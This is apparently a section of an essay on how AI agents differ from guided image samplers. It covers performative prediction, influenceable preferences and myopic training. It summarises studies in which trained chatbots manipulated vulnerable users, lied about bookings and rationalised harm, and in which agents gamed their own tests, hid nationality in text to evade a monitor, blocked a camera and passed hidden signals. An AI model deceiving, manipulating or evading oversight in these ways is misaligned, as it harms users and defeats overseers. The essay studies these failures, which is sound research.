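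A 50% horizon is also weak evidence of safety, which requires much higher reliability. If errors occur at a constant rate, an agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

However, errors do not seem to occur at a constant rate. METR runs each task six times. If every attempt at a two-hour task were an independent coin flip, only about 3% of such tasks would have the same result all six times. GPT-5 had the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, always succeeding on a third and always failing on another third. Many failures therefore come from something the agent consistently cannot do or misunderstands, and another attempt by the same agent would not catch them.

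OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines agents doing the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often they finished without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If errors occurred at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%. The agents achieved 35%. They may have repaired some of their errors, or certain kinds of task may have accounted for most of the failures. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

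These results are much weaker than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and success is harder to define. Still, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so compounding errors have not stopped agents from taking on longer work.

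### Is a self-correcting agent like a denoiser?

Defenders of the analogy can point to this progress. A programming agent writes code, runs a test, reads the error message and fixes the mistake. A diffusion model likewise removes some of an image's flaws at each step. If agents can reduce their errors faster than they make new ones, a long task need not be more dangerous than a short one.

The analogy holds when agents, like denoisers, have been trained to correct errors. A denoiser learns from noisy images paired with the noise to remove, and DAgger pairs the learner's own mistakes with an expert's corrections. Reinforcement learning also exposes agents to their own mistakes and rewards them for recovering.

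A sampler follows a schedule that specifies how much noise remains at each step, while an agent has to discover whether anything is wrong. A failing test makes a mistake easy to notice, but a misread instruction may produce no error message, and the agent will then build on the mistake for hours.

Designers can make an agent's work more like an image by keeping it reversible. They can have the agent work on a copy of the files, keep backups, and require a person's approval before it sends a payment or deletes a record. Someone who notices a bad result can then throw it away. These measures work less well for an agent that must act in the world as it goes, such as one that negotiates with suppliers.

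### Competence and errors of value

The dispute is about human values, and an agent that is good at repairing mistakes will correct an error in its values only if it can recognize the error. Suppose a company's agent has a value model that gives it a higher score when customers make fewer complaints, and the agent finds that it can raise its score by hiding the complaint form. If a website update later restores the form, a competent agent will notice and hide it again, while a clumsy one might leave it there. In the earlier table, repairing 99% of errors raised success over 1,000 steps from 37% to 99%, and it would raise success at pursuing a wrong goal by the same amount.

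Errors in the value model also build up over a long task. Suppose that all the available actions are equally good, but their scores contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Without guidance, the errors mostly cancel out. Tilting favors actions with inflated scores, so the chosen action's score is too high by an average of 1 point at β = 1 and 2 points at β = 0.5. After 100 such choices at β = 1, the agent would predict a gain of about 100 points when it had gained nothing, and it couldn't detect the error from its scores alone.

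Greater competence fixes some value errors. An agent may choose a harmful plan because it failed to predict the harm, and with a better model of the world it would choose better. A more capable system may also learn more accurately what people want. Grace's argument that more data shrinks the error in learned values relies on this kind of improvement.

Current evidence suggests that such judgment improves more slowly than skill at tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the open-ended tasks in METR's November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as is often the case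 with human values.

The gap is narrowing. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where every model was clearly below it a year earlier. But the tasks were few, and they tested research judgment, which an agent could have without sharing the values of the people it works for. To correct a flaw in its own values, an agent would also have to treat evidence from outside its value model, such as objections from the people affected, as a reason to doubt that model's scores.

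## An agent's actions change the world and the people that judge it

The classifier that guides an image sampler stays fixed during sampling, and the half-finished picture cannot change the user's idea of what a face looks like. The user is also an excellent judge, because people recognize faces almost perfectly and nearly always agree about them.

People are much worse at judging whether a plan, or the state of the world it leads to, is good. They disagree with one another, see only part of the result and may learn about the rest years later. A value model trained on their judgments can learn only what they can recognize as good. An agent can also change what these people see, believe and want.

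### Potemkin villages

Critics of the analogy made this point with a thought experiment in which many careful human inspectors replace the learned judge and examine every outcome. This is a better judge than the analogy's defenders had asked for, but an agent that optimizes for the inspectors' approval could still build a Potemkin village, a facade that looks good from where they stand. The critics concluded that if people ask an AI for something very difficult, they need to be at least as hard to fool as the task is to do.

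The tilted distribution leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a city asks an agent to clean up a river. Under the prior, a plan that cleans the water has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a plan that moves the waste away from the testing stations has a 1 in 100 chance. If the judge gives both plans the same score, the fake cleanup stays 100 times as likely as the real one at every guidance weight. To make the real cleanup 100 times as likely as the fake, the judge would have to score it 9.2β higher, which it can do only if it can tell the two apart.

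The agent in the example can build a facade without intending to deceive anyone, because it samples plans that win approval, and most of those plans are fakes. The defenders asked why an AI would build a facade unless it was already trying to deceive people, and they expected sealed simulations to prevent that. Simulations do help, because their operators can check the true state of the simulated river.

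Their other reply was that developers can keep retraining the judge alongside the agent. This works if the new labels reveal the mistake, for instance because someone finds the waste downstream. But if inspectors keep testing at the same stations, each round adds more honest labels that wrongly mark the river as clean, and the judge becomes more confident in its error.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

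Let θ stand for the parameters of the value model, so that V_θ is its score. In image guidance, θ is constant. For an agent whose judge learns from recent events, θ depends on what the agent has done:

θₜ₊₁ = g(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The agent can then get higher scores either by improving the world or by changing θ.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a simpler version of this problem, in which a model's predictions affect what it is trying to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data then follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data produced by the last one:

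θ_new = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ_old)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a news feed. Suppose a site has two equal groups of readers. Left alone, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would open a political story. The site predicts a rate of 50% + d for the first group and 50% − d for the second, and uses the predictions to decide how prominently to show the story. This moves the first group's actual rate to 60% + 0.3d and the second's to 40% − 0.3d. For the first group:

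| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before launch | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 60% to 63%, then 63.9%, and finally to 64.3%. The final prediction is exactly right, but only because it has changed the readers. The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions, because pushing the groups further apart makes individual readers easier to predict. Neither criterion measures whether the readers are better off.

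Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the model affects the data weakly enough and the loss function is sufficiently well-behaved. Under similar conditions, that model is close to optimal. The defenders' plan to retrain the judge therefore has some theoretical support when the agent has little influence over the judge's data.

Retraining can converge to the worst possible model, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Suppose a model is a single number x between −1 and 1, the data point it produces is z = 0.75x, and its loss is −xz + x²/2. Each round of retraining treats z as fixed and minimizes the loss by setting x = z, which multiplies x by 0.75. Starting from 1, x goes to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. But once we count the model's effect on z, the loss is −0.25x², which is lowest at 1 or −1 and highest at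 0. Each round therefore increases the loss, even though each new model is the best one for the data the previous model produced.

Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data change in response to the model, then accounting for that change when optimizing. This is sensible if the loss measures what people care about. If it doesn't, a system that can predict its effect on people will be better at exploiting them.

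Accuracy on recent data would not reveal the problem, because a judge can look accurate by causing the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while making predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that performative predictions can make themselves true or false.

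### Incentives that training can reveal

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by modeling its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a system causes in its own data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm's warnings turn out to be false because drivers brake in time.

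Their experiments test when a learning system exploits such a shift. In the simplest one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other varies less in the next round, which reduces later errors. Ordinary training did not teach the program to do this, because it adjusted the program using only the current error.

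The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This outer loop compares learners after their predictions have affected the data, so it can favor those that shifted the data in a way that helped them. Learners trained this way often learned to make the bad prediction, even though the measure of success had not changed.

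In a simulated news service, the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners among copies of the environment, so none could benefit from changes it had made. The method worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Companies can create the same incentive without using this algorithm. Suppose a company trains its assistant on one reply at a time, but releases several versions and keeps the one with the most loyal users after a month. The company is then rewarding effects on users that were not part of the training objective.

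### Preferences that depend on the agent

Even an accurate judge faces a problem if the agent can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each action can change both the world and the person:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same event can therefore receive different scores from the same person at different times, and the designer has to decide which scores count.

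In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, an AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them breaks even after two steps and gains 800 points over ten. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but the new Bob would want it to always show them, so no policy is best by both standards.

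We can't tell from the scores alone which version of Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, such as one where the AI is a coach who gets a reluctant patient to enjoy exercise. Any rule that forbids the influence on Bob but allows the coaching must use information beyond the scores.

They compare eight objectives a designer might choose:

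| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better, and may still reward influence |
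| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

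The flaws are more serious in some settings than others, but each objective either allows unwanted influence or makes the AI much less useful. Carroll and colleagues say ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is closest to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that persuades the rater can then be rated as highly as one that is correct.

Their conclusion is less bleak than the table. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends, students and patients without a complete theory of which changes are legitimate. An AI might learn to make similar compromises, but a simple rule about whose scores to maximize would not give it that ability.

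### Manipulation learned from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They created four settings in which bad behavior could earn good ratings:

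| Setting | Source of the good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users wanted approval for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | The booking tool failed, but users could not see this | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Users who took a risk enjoyed it at first | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Users liked agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

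At the start, the chatbot's behavior was almost entirely unproblematic in most settings, but the harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. Its safety-trained prior made harmful replies rare, though they still occurred often enough for training to reinforce them.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Averaging the divergence from the prior over all users would mostly hide this change. If conversations with the 2% diverged by 10 nats and the rest did not diverge at all, the average would be 0.2 nats.

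In a test where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them by their favorite color, without needing an obvious sign of weakness. When opening messages gave no clue, it had to find out who was vulnerable during the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with others.

Two common safeguards did not solve the problem. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even though the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but it learned to talk users out of their plans instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit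 New York in such weather.

When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer reading this reasoning would find concern for the user's well-being, often alongside a willingness to deceive the user.

The study shows that training can produce such behavior, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The models are also old and small, although the effect appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

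Studies with real people have found similar effects. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The sycophantic model tested by Cheng, Lee and colleagues also changed its raters' opinions, and the raters approved of the model.

### Ordinary persuasion on an extraordinary scale

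A behavioral prior offers little protection against such influence, because persuasion is ordinary human behavior. People reassure, flatter, leave out inconvenient facts and recommend what they sell. If one in five replies in the record includes gentle encouragement, an agent can always include it while diverging from the prior by only about 1.6 nats per reply.

The effect can be much larger than anything in the record, because one model talks to so many people. Suppose a chatbot would normally recommend each of two candidates half the time, and guidance raises one of them to 51%. The divergence is only 0.0002 nats per conversation, which no reasonable KL limit would prevent. Over a million conversations, the favored candidate gets 10,000 extra recommendations. The total divergence is 200 nats, but a per-conversation limit isn't checked against that total.

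Human advisers have biases too, but these partly cancel out. If a million independent advisers each lean toward one candidate or the other by about 1 percentage point at random, their average lean is about 0.001 points. If the advisers are instead copies of one model, they all lean the same way, so the average remains about 1 point. Human advisers are not fully independent, since they read the same newspapers, but they vary much more than copies of one model do.

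A prior learned from individual conversations contains no examples of one adviser speaking to a million people at once. Developers could measure and limit total influence across all conversations, but they would first have to decide which opinions to track and which changes are acceptable.

### When an agent's output becomes part of the prior

An agent can also change its successors' prior. People publish text that AI systems have written, and developers may train the next model on it along with human writing. That model's behavioral prior then partly describes what earlier agents did under guidance.

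Suppose 10% of human replies contain flattery, and guidance triples the odds of flattery each time. If half of the text for each new prior comes from the previous guided model and half from people, the rates change as follows:

| Prior trained on | Flattery under the prior | Flattery after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 10% | 25% |
| Mixed text, first round | 17.5% | 39% |
| Mixed text, second round | 24% | 49% |
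| Mixed text, many rounds | 37% | 64% |

In the long run, the guided model diverges from its current prior by only 0.15 nats, but from the original human prior by 0.85 nats. The effect depends on the share of AI text. If that share is 10% instead of half, flattery under the prior settles at only about 12%.

The calculation assumes that people keep flattering one another at the same rate. If they pick up habits from the chatbots they use, the human half of the data will shift too, and removing AI-written text will not restore the original prior.

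Image priors can drift in the same way when generated pictures enter training collections. But people can still compare a picture with a real face, whereas the standards they use to judge conduct may have shifted too. Developers can keep an archive of text from before chatbots were common and measure divergence from it, although the archive becomes less useful as the world changes.

### Shorter horizons

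Myopic training, which gives an agent credit only for immediate results, can discourage it from changing its judges. If later scores earn the agent no credit, it has no reason to change the person who will give them.

Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive for influence that takes a long time to produce reward, as with Bob. But they find that it can also keep an agent from accounting for the long-term harm its influence does. Clickbait gets clicks right away but erodes readers' trust over time, so only an agent with a long horizon has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

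Their main theorem on the subject covers cases where one irreversible change in a person leads to higher average scores than the agent could ever get without it. If the agent maximizes the person's scores as they come in, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to cause that change. This is a serious problem for agents that work on projects lasting weeks or months.

Short horizons alone do not prevent manipulation, however. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on conversations in which it had only one or two turns, and it still learned to manipulate users. In exploratory tests with up to ten turns, harmful behavior did not increase much, but the training was unstable, so these tests are weak evidence of what would happen with better methods.

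### Approval before the outcome

A myopic agent may also be bad at tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore foresight without rewarding the agent for later results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it earns

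immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens. In the river example, the agent would get no credit for clean readings at the testing stations next month. It would have a reason to move the waste only if the overseer thought in advance that this was a good step.

Three small experiments compared MONA with ordinary training. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned points for passing its own tests. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, so it scored high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to a lower score but better programs.

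In the second, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version. By design, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one case, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

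The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with a box so it could push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the plan achieves. In one version of the loan experiment, approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision. The agent quickly learned to pass hidden information to the copy.

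MONA brings an agent closer to image guidance, because nothing the agent does later can affect the judgment of its current step. But that judgment can still be wrong. The agent can gain by describing a bad step attractively, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot prevent flattery or any other trick that works in a single step. They recommend dividing a task into steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

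MONA also makes agents less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert observers first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance. Training with MONA sacrifices such discoveries to avoid harmful plans that people would not understand. When Farquhar and colleagues published the method, they recommended it for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, not for the systems of the time.

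### Scoring by the original preferences

Designers could instead record what people want before the agent acts and use those preferences throughout. The agent then gains nothing directly from changing the judge, so in the example with Bob, it would leave him alone.

But this objective preserves whatever preferences people have at the start. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers record his preferences, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he begins to doubt them, it tries to change him back. Carroll and colleagues add that recording his preferences again later may not help, because the AI keeps Bob in a state where he will express the same ones.

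An agent can also change people in ways they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is unhappy throughout.

The last of the eight objectives in the table is more cautious. It lets the AI act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. This permits helpful influence, such as teaching someone a skill that all their possible selves would value. For Bob, however, the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing, and the more an AI can change people, the more versions of them have to agree.

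One defender of the analogy proposed avoiding preferences by having the AI maximize human empowerment, the range of futures people can bring about. Persuading people to want something else would not directly raise this score, so the proposal removes one motive for manipulation. A critic doubted that the concept would hold up under strong optimization, and the defender accepted that any practical measure of it might be exploitable. The score would also not fall if an AI left people all their options but persuaded them to always choose the same one.
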